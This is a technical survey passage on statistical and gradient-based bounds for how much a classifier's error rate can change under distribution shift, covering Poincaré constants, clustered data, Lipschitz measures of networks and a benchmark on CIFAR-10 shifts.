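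An ordinary confidence interval leaves out the term $v/m$, because the spread within one sample hardly depends on it. To estimate this term from a single data set, Jeong and Rothenhäusler compute the same quantity in several ways, for example by regressions with different control variables. If the estimates would agree without noise, their variance measures the combined noise from sampling and the random shift. Otherwise, an interval based on that variance is too wide.

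*Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2024) extends the model to several shifted data sets that may resemble one another. Under the model, the averages of unrelated functions all change by similar amounts, measured in units of each function's standard deviation. We can therefore estimate the strength of the shift from many features whose averages we know, then apply that estimate to the loss. The shift may also change how the labels depend on the inputs.

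They checked the prediction on gene activity in human tissues. For each of 1,000 random gene pairs, they used the product of the two genes' activity as the function. The standardised differences from brain cortex tissue followed a normal distribution, as expected under the model. In a second test, they predicted incomes in other states from California and Puerto Rico data, choosing each source's weight by comparing the shares of about 500 occupations. For Washington State, the weight on Puerto Rico was close to zero, and the prediction error stayed low as they added Puerto Rican data. The error rose when they instead weighted all people equally or reweighted them individually.

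A shift with a definite direction does not fit the model. When the mean in the running example moves by 0.5, the standardised average of $x$ changes by 0.5, that of $x^2$ by 0.18, and that of the third Hermite polynomial by 0.05. An estimate based mostly on functions like the third would badly understate the change in the error rate, which is 0.30 of the loss's standard deviation. A plot of the standardised changes can show this unevenness if the chosen functions include those whose averages change most.

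### Learning from many sites

The most direct approach is to measure the risk at many sites. We then need no parameter and no slope, but must allow for having seen only some sites and a limited number of inputs at each. *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* bounds the whole distribution of risks in this way. Let $\hat R_k$ be the measured risk at site $k$, from $n_k$ inputs. If the $K$ measured sites and the new site are independent draws from one population, then with probability $1-\alpha$, for every threshold $\lambda$ at once,

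$$\Pr(R \ge \lambda) \le \frac1K\,\#\!\left\{k : \hat R_k \ge \lambda-\sqrt{\tfrac{\log((K+1)/\alpha)}{2n_k}}\right\}+\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(2(K+1)/\alpha)}{2K}}.$$

The first square root allows for sampling error within a site, and the second for the limited number of sites. With 500 sites, 1,000 labelled inputs at each and 95% confidence, the square roots are 0.068 and 0.100. If no measured error rate exceeded 20%, at most 10% of new sites would have a true error rate of 27% or more. With 20 sites, the second square root alone is 0.41, which is too large for a useful bound on how often rare bad sites occur, however many inputs each site provides.

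The paper's experiments simulated 1,000 sites from each of four image collections, with 1,000 images per site. The team distorted the images differently at each site, changed the mix of classes, or did both. Bounds computed from 500 sites held for the full population. The simulated sites were drawn independently, but real cameras in one valley share weather and vegetation, so 500 of them may provide much less information than 500 independent ones.

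If the new sites come from a different population, the chi-squared bound can be applied to sites instead of inputs. Suppose 10% of the old population's sites have an unacceptable error rate, and the chi-squared divergence between the old and new populations of sites is 0.284. The share of unacceptable sites in the new population is then at most $0.1+0.533\times0.3 = 0.26$. This bound applies when the new population is a different mix of the same kinds of site. For new kinds of site, the paper uses a Wasserstein distance between populations, and each old site must report its worst-case loss within several distances of its own data. The theorem limits only the average risk. In an experiment, similar limits held for the whole distribution of risks, but this extension has not been proved.

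A family described by a parameter can fail more abruptly when a shift changes something the parameter doesn't measure. If the ecologist's sites have differed only in average darkness, her estimate of $\tau$ doesn't account for a site where darkness varies more. That greater variation can raise the risk while $\theta$ stays at 0. She could add the standard deviation of darkness as a second parameter, but only if she had thought of it or seen it vary.

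### Variation between training runs

All these spreads concern one fixed classifier. Training the same network again with a different random seed also changes its error rate, even on the same test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, separated real differences between such networks from the luck of a finite test set. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that misclassify test image $i$, an unbiased estimate of the variance of the true error rate is

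$$\frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\text{test error})-\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right).$$

The sum is the variance we would see if each network's errors on different images were independent. Over 60,000 runs on CIFAR-10, the test error had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and independent errors would produce a standard deviation of 0.145. The true error rate had an estimated standard deviation of only 0.033 points. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the standard deviation was 0.118 points for the test error and 0.034 for the true error rate.

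These small figures apply to standard training and to test images from the same distribution as the training images. On three shifted versions of ImageNet, the same 1,000 networks had standard deviations of 0.18 to 0.26 points. Jordan leaves open why the spread grows so much, but two networks with the same source risk can make errors on different inputs, and the shift may make one network's errors more common than the other's. On the sketches, where the spread was largest, a risk change measured on one network has an uncertainty of about 0.26 points if it is used to describe the training method. This uncertainty does not apply to someone who will use that particular network.

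## Do real data satisfy the inequalities that the bounds assume?

The gradient bounds on the risk change require the Poincaré constant of the source inputs. We know it for Gaussians, but photographs do not follow a Gaussian distribution. For example, many camera traps take colour pictures by day and infrared ones at night, so their pictures form two groups with little in between.

### Two clusters with a gap between them

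Suppose that half of the pictures have normally distributed darkness with mean 0, the other half have normally distributed darkness with mean $D$, and both groups have variance 1. Consider a function of darkness that is 0 on the bright side, 1 on the dark side, and rises linearly over a stretch of length 1 midway between the two means. Its variance is close to ¼. Its slope is 1 on the stretch and 0 elsewhere, so its mean squared gradient is the share of pictures in the stretch. The Poincaré constant must be at least the variance divided by the mean squared gradient, which is about ¼ divided by that share.

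| Distance $D$ | Variance of darkness | Share of pictures in the middle stretch | Poincaré constant is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 0.60% | 42 |
| 8 | 17 | 0.023% | 1,090 |
| 10 | 26 | 0.00034% | 74,000 |

With the best curve in place of the straight line, this lower limit grows as $e^{D^2/8}/D$.

If no picture falls in the gap, the constant is infinite, as it was for the pictures with the middle range of darkness removed. A network that is right on every day picture and wrong on every night picture then has zero gradient at every input, but its risk has a variance of ¼. If the share of night pictures rises from 50% to 60%, the error rate also rises from 50% to 60%.

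The classifier of the running example with $s=1$ has the same problem in a milder form. For $D=6$, its risk is 0.079 by day and 0.998 at night, and its mean squared gradient over all pictures is 0.0123. With $C=1$, which is correct for each cluster alone, the inequality would limit the variance of the risk to 0.0123, but the true variance is 0.220. Any valid constant is at least 42, which puts the limit above 0.5. This limit is useless because the variance cannot exceed ¼.

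### Treating the clusters separately

The law of total variance offers a repair. Let cluster $k$ make up a share $\pi_k$ of the source, with input distribution $P_k$, Poincaré constant $C_k$ and average risk $R_k$, and let $R$ be the overall source risk. Applying the Poincaré inequality only within clusters gives

$$\mathrm{Var}_P(r) \le \sum_k \pi_k C_k\,\mathbb{E}_{P_k}\big[\lVert\nabla r\rVert^2\big] + \sum_k \pi_k (R_k - R)^2.$$

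The last sum is the variance between clusters. We can estimate it without a gradient, using the error rate on labelled pictures from each cluster. In the example it is 0.211, and the gradient sum is 0.012. Together they give an upper bound of 0.224 on the variance, just above the true value of 0.220.

The same split shows which shifts each part covers. If the target has shares $q_k$ and distributions $Q_k$ within the clusters, then

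$$\Delta = \sum_k (q_k - \pi_k) R_k + \sum_k q_k\big(\mathbb{E}_{Q_k}[r] - R_k\big).$$

The first sum is the effect of a new mix of clusters, and we can compute it exactly if we know the new shares. When night pictures rise from 50% to 60%, this sum is 0.092. The second sum is the effect of changes within clusters, and the Poincaré bound limits each of its terms to $q_k$ times the square root of $C_k\,\mathbb{E}_{P_k}\lVert\nabla r\rVert^2\,\chi^2(Q_k\Vert P_k)$.

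If every picture becomes darker by 0.5 and the mix stays the same, the bound with the split limits the increase in risk to 0.047, and the true increase is 0.034. Without the split, the chi-squared bound with a variance of 0.224 gives 0.25, because it also covers shifts of equal size that change the mix.

Neither part covers a new cluster, such as pictures through a fogged lens, because the source contains no evidence about the risk there.

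The formulas hold however the ecologist chooses the groups, for instance by species or by site. But $C_k$ is small only if group $k$ has no gaps of its own. Smaller groups are less likely to have gaps, though each has fewer labelled pictures for estimating $R_k$.

### Is the assumption mild?

Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2024), in *The Impact of Geometric Complexity on Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argue that the Poincaré inequality is "a mild and natural assumption". It holds for Gaussians, mixtures of Gaussians, mixtures of a Gaussian with a uniform distribution, and all log-concave distributions. They regard the exceptions as pathological, of the kind made by artificially joining pieces that don't overlap. They note that other researchers have assumed the inequality for real images to help generative networks converge.

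That list shows that the constant is finite for many distributions, but the constant must also be small for a bound to be useful. The pair of clusters at distance 6 and the pair at distance 10 are both Gaussian mixtures, so both are on the list. For the pair at distance 10, the bound multiplies the root mean square gradient by at least 272. Munn and colleagues acknowledge that the constant can be very large and attribute this to the spread of the data. In the table, the gap between the clusters matters far more than the spread. Increasing the distance from 6 to 10 raises the variance only from 10 to 26, but raises the lower limit on the constant from 42 to 74,000. Spread alone can also make the constant large, as it did for the 10,000 correlated normal coordinates.

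The main theorem of the 2024 paper also shows why it matters which distribution satisfies the inequality. The theorem concerns neural collapse, the tendency of trained networks to give all images of a class nearly the same features. It assumes the inequality for the whole input distribution, but its proof applies the inequality within each class, with the same constant. The assumption does not justify that step. If darkness is uniform between 0 and 3, the whole distribution has no gap, but a class that occupies only the ranges 0 to 1 and 2 to 3 has one. The proof needs the inequality within each class, just as the repaired risk bound needs it within each cluster.

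Applied papers often give no value for the constant. *Zero-shot causal learning* (Nilforoshan, Moor and colleagues, 2023) bounds the error of a method that predicts the effects of new drugs. The bound includes the Poincaré constant of the distribution of drug descriptions, which are lists of numbers that encode what is known about each drug, but the paper doesn't specify the constant's value. One of its data sets has 745 single drugs, and gaps between the descriptions of different kinds of drug seem quite likely.

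### Data made from Gaussian noise

There is one case in which we can get an upper limit on the constant without any assumption about gaps. Suppose a generator $G$ turns standard normal noise $Z$ into images, and its Lipschitz constant is $L$. For any smooth function $f$ of the image, the Gaussian Poincaré inequality and the chain rule give

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f(G(Z))\big) \le \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla (f\circ G)(Z)\rVert^2\big] \le L^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla f(G(Z))\rVert^2\big].$$

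The generated images therefore have a Poincaré constant of at most $L^2$, however many dimensions the noise has. If each class has its own generator with constant $L_k$, then $C_k \le L_k^2$ within each class.

The limit is only useful if $L$ is moderate, and Tam and colleagues show that separated clusters force it up. Let the gap have width $h$ and contain a share $\eta$ of the images, and let at least a share $\beta$ lie on each side. The generator must send part of the noise to each side. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the boundary between these two parts has a measure of at least $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\beta))$. The noise that lands in the gap forms a layer along this boundary with an average thickness of at most $\eta/\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\beta))$, and the generator has to stretch it across the whole gap. So

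$$L \ge \frac{h\,\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\beta))}{\eta}.$$

For the clusters at distance 6, the middle stretch has $h=1$ and $\eta=0.0060$, so $L$ is at least 67. The increasing map that turns a normal variable into this mixture has a maximum slope of $e^{D^2/8} = 90$. The square of that slope, 8,100, is an upper limit on the Poincaré constant. It is far above the lower limit of 42 because it treats the map as if it were equally steep everywhere. The mean squared slope is a fairer comparison. Tam and colleagues prove that it is at least a constant times $e^{D^2/8}/D$, which grows at the same rate as the lower limit on the Poincaré constant.

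A generator with a smaller Lipschitz constant cannot reproduce the gap. If $L=10$, about 4% of its images must fall in a middle stretch of width 1, compared with 0.00034% of real pictures from the clusters at distance 10. The generated pictures have a Poincaré constant of at most 100, while the real ones have a constant of at least 74,000. A constant computed from a generator may therefore be much too small for the photographs it imitates. Generators can also lose a cluster altogether, as one did when Tam and colleagues fitted a normalising flow, a generator whose map is invertible, to a mixture of two Gaussians.

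### Measured concentration of image data

Research on adversarial examples provides some measurements on real images. A distribution is concentrated if the probability of any set that has noticeable probability grows quickly when we enlarge the set by a small distance. If image data were strongly concentrated, most images would be close to a misclassified one for any classifier that makes some errors, and adversarial examples would be unavoidable. Gaussian noise around a single photograph, as in the tests by Ford and colleagues, is concentrated in this way, but the distribution of all photographs may not be.

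In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched image data for the set $E$ with probability at least $\alpha$ whose enlargement $E_\epsilon$ by a distance $\epsilon$ has the smallest probability. They considered only simple sets, because a search over all sets would find some that look isolated only by accident in a finite sample. When each pixel value could change by up to $\epsilon$, each candidate was everything outside a union of boxes. They proved that the measured minimum approaches the true one if the number of boxes and the number of images grow together at suitable rates.

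The search was heuristic and could miss better sets. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched over half-spaces, whose distance from an image is simple to calculate. If distance is measured by the largest change to any pixel, an image $x$ outside the half-space $w\cdot x + b \le 0$ is at distance $(w\cdot x+b)/\lVert w\rVert_1$ from it, where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. They took the directions in which the data vary most, tried several modifications of each, and kept the half-space that grew least. They used half of each data set for the search and the other half to measure the result.

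| Data | Starting probability | Largest change per value | After enlargement, using boxes | After enlargement, using half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 784 dimensions | 5% | 1.0 | 89.8% | 26.4% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.1 | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.4 | 9.9% | 2.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 5% | 0.3 | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| SVHN | 5% | 0.01 | 10.2% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
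| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |

For the Gaussian data, the exact minimum is 26.0%, so the half-space search came very close to it and the boxes were far off. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the true minimum must lie between 5% and about 6.3%. The lower limit is 5% because enlarging a set cannot shrink it.

A classifier with a 5% error rate could therefore, in principle, still classify nearly 94% of images correctly under attack. The leading networks tested by Bai and colleagues classified an average of 57.7% correctly under changes of the same size. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration does not explain why current networks are so vulnerable. They add that the classifier in this argument may be impossible to learn, since it is wrong on every image in one half-space and right on all others.

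Weak concentration helps defend against adversarial examples, but it loosens the gradient bounds. If a set of images grows slowly, a function can rise from 0 to 1 around it with a small mean squared gradient, as in the gap between the two clusters. Each slowly growing set therefore gives a *lower* limit on the constants, whereas a risk bound requires an upper limit, which would have to account for every possible set.

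We can compute one such lower limit for MNIST. Mahloujifar and colleagues report that *Adversarial Spheres* found a set containing 1% of the digits at an average Euclidean distance of 6.59 from all digits. Let $Q$ be the source restricted to this set, so that its KL divergence from the source is $\log 100 = 4.6$. Turning the source into $Q$ requires moving probability mass an average distance of at least 6.59, so the transport inequality $W \le \sqrt{2C\,\mathrm{KL}}$ can hold only if $C$ is at least $6.59^2/9.21 = 4.7$. The log-Sobolev constant is at least as large.

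### Concentration from generators and the role of labels

Other estimates rely on generators. Fawzi and colleagues (2018) proved a limit on the robustness of any classifier when a smooth generator produces the data, and estimated the smoothness of generators for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, object that this argument requires the noise for different classes to lie close together, which fails if the classes form separate clusters. They use one generator per class. If class $i$ has a share $p_i$ and an error rate $R_i$, and its generator has Lipschitz constant $L_i$ near all but a fraction $\delta$ of noise inputs, then the error rate when each image can move by $\epsilon$ is at least

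$$\sum_i p_i\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(R_i)+\frac{\epsilon}{L_i}\right)-\delta.$$

The result depends strongly on how errors are divided among the classes. With ten equally common classes, $\epsilon = L_i$ and $\delta=0$, an error rate of 5% in every class limits accuracy under attack to at most 74%. If the same number of errors all fall in one class, the classifier is wrong on half of that class and the limit is 92%, because an attacker can't use these errors against images from the other nine classes. The 75% figure that Zhang and colleagues give for classifiers with an error rate of at least 5% therefore requires the errors to be spread evenly.

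On images from generators trained on MNIST and ImageNet, trained networks again fell well short of the theoretical limit. These results apply to the generated images, which may be more concentrated than the real ones if the generators partly fill gaps in the real distribution.

*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) questions the limit because the standard calculation ignores the labels and covers every conceivable classifier with enough errors, including ones no training method would produce. On this view, it is unsurprising that real networks are much less robust than the limit.

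A similar objection applies to the Poincaré constant, which has to hold for every smooth function. The risk of a trained network may be far from the worst case. We could replace the constant with the ratio of the variance of $r$ to its mean squared gradient, but computing that ratio requires the variance that the inequality was meant to bound.

### Estimating the constant from samples

Pillaud-Vivien, Bach and colleagues (2020) studied how to estimate the Poincaré constant from data. Any such estimator has to restrict the functions it considers, because otherwise the estimate is always infinite. Munn and colleagues (2023) note that a distribution on finitely many points violates the Poincaré inequality, just as one with a gap does, and a data set is always a distribution on finitely many points.

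If we allow only linear functions, the estimate is the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix, which is easy to compute but does not detect gaps. For the two clusters at distance 10, it would be about 26. A richer set of functions can detect the gap, but can measure it only if the sample contains some points inside it. Only about one picture in 300,000 falls in the middle stretch, so with 10,000 pictures we could not tell a constant of 74,000 from an infinite one.

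The opposite error also occurs in high dimensions. For example, the true constant for a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions is 1. If we draw 3,000 independent samples from it and split them randomly into two halves, some linear function equals 0 on the whole first half and 1 on the whole second half, because there are more dimensions than samples. If we then flatten this function near the values 0 and 1, its gradient is zero at every sample but its variance is ¼, so the estimated constant is infinite.

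The estimator must therefore rule out functions that fit the sample this closely, for example by penalising complicated or steep ones. If it also excludes the functions that reveal a real gap, the estimate is too small, and a risk bound that uses it can fail. Estimation is more realistic for a few known quantities, such as brightness and time of day, than for whole photographs.

### What holds without a constant for the whole distribution

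Some theorems need less than a single constant for the whole distribution. The universal law of robustness, due to Bubeck and Sellke (2021), says that fitting noisy labels smoothly takes far more parameters than merely fitting them. Suppose a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ noisy examples in $d$ dimensions so closely that its mean squared error is below the noise level by a margin $\varepsilon$. Then, up to logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

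$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

The law assumes isoperimetry, meaning that every function with Lipschitz constant $L$ has Gaussian tails:

$$P\big(\lvert f-\mathbb{E}_P[f]\rvert \ge t\big) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\right).$$

The factor $d$ corresponds to a scale on which a typical input has length about 1. Munn and colleagues treat this assumption as equivalent to a Poincaré inequality, but it is stronger, because a Poincaré inequality guarantees only exponential tails.

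Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, shows how much of the law still holds under weaker assumptions. With exponential tails the rate is the same, but only if the model is not too large for the sample. For 50,000 examples, his condition allows fewer than about 790,000 parameters, and he proves that some condition of this kind is necessary. His result covers log-concave inputs, with a constant $c$ that grows at most as $\log d$. Without any concentration assumption, the best comparable law he cites, for inputs in a bounded region, has the rate $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/p}$. For $d=3{,}072$, isoperimetry therefore strengthens the conclusion by a factor of 55.

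For mixtures, the law requires isoperimetry only within each component. It then holds with the weighted average of the components' constants, even if the components don't overlap and the mixture as a whole has no finite constant. If 99% of the inputs come from a component with $c=1$ and 1% from one with $c=100$, the average is 1.99, and the lower limit on the Lipschitz constant is seven times as high as it would be with $c=100$. The theorem requires many examples per component. With two components, a margin of ½ and 95% confidence, it needs at least about 212,000 examples.

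The proof first conditions on the component that each input came from, as the repaired risk bound does with clusters, but it needs no term for differences between components. The law concerns how closely a model fits label noise. That noise averages out within each component, so predicting a different constant for each component hardly improves the fit. The bound on the risk change does need such a term, because the clusters have really different error rates and those differences do not average out. The ecologist has to measure them with labelled pictures from every cluster.

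## How loose are the gradient bounds for trained networks?

The Poincaré constant of real photographs is hard to estimate, but software can compute the gradient of a network's loss at any labelled image. If the labels are certain, this is also the gradient of the pointwise risk, so its mean square over test images gives the classifier's part of the bound. A small share of the images usually contributes almost all of that mean.

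### The input gradient of the cross-entropy loss

A network for $K$ classes turns an input $x$ into $K$ scores $f_1(x),\dots,f_K(x)$, the logits. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities $p_k = e^{f_k}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$, and the cross-entropy loss for the true label $y$ is

$$\ell = -\log p_y = \log\sum_j e^{f_j} - f_y.$$

Its derivative with respect to $f_k$ is $p_k$, minus 1 if $k$ is the true label. The chain rule then gives

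$$\nabla_x \ell = J(x)^\top (p - e_y),$$

where the Jacobian $J(x)$ is the table of derivatives of the logits with respect to the input, and $e_y$ has a 1 in position $y$ and zeros elsewhere. The vector $p-e_y$ is the prediction error. Its length lies between $1-p_y$ and $\sqrt2\,(1-p_y)$.

The squared length of the prediction error is at most 0.000002 when the network gives the true label a probability of 0.999, and about 2 when it gives a wrong label that probability. If the logits are equally steep at every image, the misclassified image contributes about a million times as much to the mean squared gradient as the correctly classified one. An image on which the network splits its probability evenly between the true label and one other contributes a quarter as much as the misclassified one. If a network gives a wrong label a probability of 0.999 on 5% of test images and gives the true label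 that probability on the rest, the misclassified images contribute 99.998% of the mean squared gradient.

The precision of an estimate therefore depends on how many such images the sample contains. Let a share $q$ of the images have gradients that matter. Among these, let $\kappa$ be the average fourth power of the gradient norm divided by the square of its average second power. With $n$ images, the standard error of the mean squared gradient, as a fraction of its value, is

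$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa/q-1}{n}}.$$

If all the gradients that matter have the same norm, then $\kappa=1$, and with $q = 5\%$ we need 1,900 images for a standard error of 10%. If their squared norms follow a lognormal distribution in which one standard deviation is a factor of 7.4, then $\kappa = 55$ and we need about 109,000 images for the same standard error. In that case, the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would give a standard error of a third. The bound takes the square root of the mean squared gradient, which roughly halves the relative error. Using held-out images is also important, because training pushes the prediction error on the training images towards zero.

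The loss $1-p_y$, an alternative to cross-entropy, lies between 0 and 1 and is closer to an error rate. Its gradient is $p_y\,J^\top(p-e_y)$, which is tiny for confidently wrong images as well as confidently right ones, because $p_y$ is nearly zero when the model is confidently wrong. If the Jacobian multiplies the length of every prediction error in the example by 10, the mean squared gradient of this loss is 0.0002, while its variance is 0.047. The Poincaré inequality then holds only if its constant is at least 237, even if the inputs have a variance of 1 in every direction. Either the constant is that large, or the sample has missed the uncertain images that lie between those classified correctly and those classified incorrectly.

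### Three measures of steepness

The Lipschitz bound depends on the steepest slope anywhere, which is NP-hard to compute exactly for neural networks. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) gives the standard upper limit on a network's Lipschitz constant, which is the product of its layers' spectral norms. This limit holds because a linear layer stretches distances by at most its spectral norm (its largest singular value), and common activation functions such as ReLU do not stretch them.

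The product of the layers' norms can be far too large as a bound on the gradient, because one layer may shrink the directions that another stretches. Suppose the first layer multiplies one coordinate by 10 and the other by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. The two layers together leave every distance unchanged, but the product of their norms is 100.

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared the product with the largest and average Jacobian norms on the training images. For ResNet50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, the product exceeded the largest norm they found by about 40 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 6 per layer if spread evenly over 50 layers. The product was already around $10^{27}$ before training. Vision transformers have no finite upper limit of this kind, because their attention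 layers multiply parts of the input by one another.

The largest gradient norm on the data is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, because the network may be steeper elsewhere. Khromov and Singh checked the gap in a small example with 45 training points in the plane. The largest norm was 136 at the training points and 144 over a million points covering the whole region, while the product bound was 389. The network was steepest near the boundaries between classes, and the training points were also near those boundaries.

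In an experiment with ResNet18 on ImageNet, pairs of the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms were averaged, and the norms were measured again at these mixtures. The norms increased by less than a factor of two. This suggests that the network's true Lipschitz constant is much closer to the largest measured norm than to the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, although a search over mixtures of images cannot prove it.

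Even finding the largest Jacobian norm on the ImageNet training set takes almost as much computation as a full training run, Khromov and Singh estimate, because there are about 1.2 million images and each Jacobian has 1,000 by 150,528 entries. For ResNet18, the largest norm in samples of 50,000 images averaged 220, which is 21% below the value of about 279 for the whole set. Samples of 400,000 still fell 6% short. The gradient of the loss takes much less computation, because it needs one backward pass per image instead of a whole Jacobian.

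If the Lipschitz constant of ResNet18's logits is 279, that of the cross-entropy loss is at most $\sqrt2\times279 = 394$. The bound then allows the loss to rise by 3.9 when images move by 0.01 on average, while guessing uniformly among 1,000 classes gives a loss of 6.9. A move of 0.01 spread evenly over an image's 150,528 colour values changes each by about 0.00003, which is too little to see. The Lipschitz bound is therefore very loose for ordinary small changes, even with the smallest constant consistent with the measurements.

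The Jacobian norm, the steepest slope of the logits at a point, also overstates how much the logits change between real inputs. In a small network trained on sequences of 40 numbers, the largest Jacobian norm was 19.4, but the logits changed by at most 8.8 times the distance between any two training inputs.

The average Jacobian norm grows more slowly with depth than the largest norm or the product. In fully connected networks with up to five hidden layers, doubling the depth multiplied the product by about 10, the largest norm by 4 and the average by 2.3. The gap between bounds based on the average norm and the product therefore widens as networks get deeper. Late in ResNet50's training, the largest and average norms both grew roughly as the square root of training time, while the product grew as its seventh power.

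### Geometric complexity

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, define the geometric complexity of a network as the mean squared Jacobian norm over a data set $D$:

$$\mathrm{GC}(f,D) = \frac1{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\lVert J(x)\rVert_F^2.$$

The subscript $F$ denotes the Frobenius norm, whose square is the sum of the squared entries. Because the squared length of the prediction error is at most 2, the mean squared gradient of the cross-entropy loss is at most $2\,\mathrm{GC}$. This limit requires no labels, but it is far too high for an accurate network. In the example with a 5% error rate, it is at least 20 times the mean squared gradient, because it is computed as if the network had confidently misclassified every image.

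Geometric complexity follows test performance in several experiments. When Dherin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10, the test loss fell, rose and then fell again, and geometric complexity did the same. Penalties on large weights, large spectral norms and sharp changes in the loss as the weights vary each lowered geometric complexity. In 2023, Munn and colleagues found that geometric complexity rose during training along with the gap between training and test accuracy. This held on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with both the original labels and random ones.

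These experiments concern new images from the same distribution, so they don't show how a network responds to a shift. A low geometric complexity doesn't guarantee a low risk either. A network that always returns the same logits has a geometric complexity of zero, but its error rate is high when several classes are common.

The result also depends on where we average the gradient. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos (2026), in *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products*, study models that add up products of one-dimensional functions, one for each input coordinate. They show that such a model can fit its training data perfectly while its mean squared gradient over the unit cube is exponentially small. If each function has a root mean square of ½, a product over 50 coordinates has a root mean square below $10^{-15}$. The model is close to zero almost everywhere and rises only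 around the training points. An average over the cube misses those places, so they penalise the gradient in small boxes around the training points. The average in the risk bound must likewise run over the source distribution.

### A benchmark under controlled shift

Comparing many networks under the same shift tests whether the gradient carries useful information. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10: a simple three-layer network, ResNetV2-32 and Network in Network. They varied the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, dropout, weight decay and random seed, and for Network in Network also the depth and width. The shifted images came from CIFAR-10-C, which contains corrupted versions of the test images, and CIFAR-10-P, which contains short sequences of small perturbations.

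The team computed about 40 measures for each network from the source data, then checked whether higher values went with larger losses of accuracy. Each comparison used networks that differed in only one training setting. A measure's score is the share of network pairs it orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly, averaged over the comparisons. The last two columns below concern the drop from clean to shifted test accuracy, which is the risk change $\Delta$ for the zero-one loss.

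| Measure | Training to clean test | Clean to corrupted | Clean to perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the input gradient | −0.03 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Cross-entropy on source data | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Adaptive sharpness (response to changes in the weights) | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.06 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Number of parameters | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

The input-gradient norm scored highest of all the measures on both shifts, although its lead over two others on CIFAR-10-P was negligible. Adaptive sharpness, the best predictor of the ordinary gap between training and test accuracy, did much worse under shift. But a score of 0.22 means that, without ties, the measure orders only 61% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance. On the corrupted images, the score was 0.25 when the networks differed in weight decay and −0.08 when they differed in learning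 rate, so the measure could mislead someone choosing a learning rate.

The cross-entropy on the source data also partly predicts the drop in accuracy. The gradient of the loss is the Jacobian times the prediction error, so some of the gradient's predictive power may come from the prediction error rather than the steepness of the network.

Nakai and colleagues also used each measure to pick one network from each of 26 sets of candidates. They scored each pick on a scale from 0 (the smallest gap between training and shifted accuracy in the set) to 1 (the largest). Picking the network with the smallest input gradient gave an average score of 0.135, picking the one with the highest accuracy on clean validation images gave 0.178, and picking at random gave 0.394. The 95% intervals for the first two overlap considerably. The comparison included only networks with a training cross-entropy of at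 most 0.01, a limit the team did not fix in advance. They also warn that a network with a small gap can still have low accuracy on both training and shifted images.

All the networks in a comparison are tested on the same shift, so they share the same Poincaré constant and chi-squared divergence. The benchmark therefore tests whether the gradient helps rank classifiers, not how close the bound is to the true change. It covers small convolutional networks and artificial changes to images, so the ranking may differ for transformers or new camera sites.

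### Steep places that the source data miss

Munn and colleagues give a simple function that is steep only where there are no data. It equals 0 for $x\le0$, rises linearly to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. If every source input lies below 0, its geometric complexity is 0, although its Lipschitz constant is 1. If the risk is such a function and the inputs shift above 1, the error rate rises from 0% to 100%. The gradient bound remains valid only because the chi-squared divergence is then infinite.

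In practice, the danger is that a sample misses a steep region that the source rarely reaches. Suppose darkness is standard normal at the old site, and the risk rises linearly from 0 at a darkness of 4 to 1 at 5. Only 0.003% of source pictures fall in that range, so a sample of 10,000 has a 73% chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, the measured gradient is zero, and so is the computed bound.

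If the mean darkness moves by 3, the error rate rises from almost zero to 7.5%. The bound computed from the true mean squared gradient is 0.50, which is valid but loose. It multiplies a root mean square gradient of 0.0056 by $\sqrt{\chi^2} = 90$, so a small absolute error in the gradient becomes a large error in the bound. We would need about 3 million pictures to estimate this mean squared gradient to within 10%.

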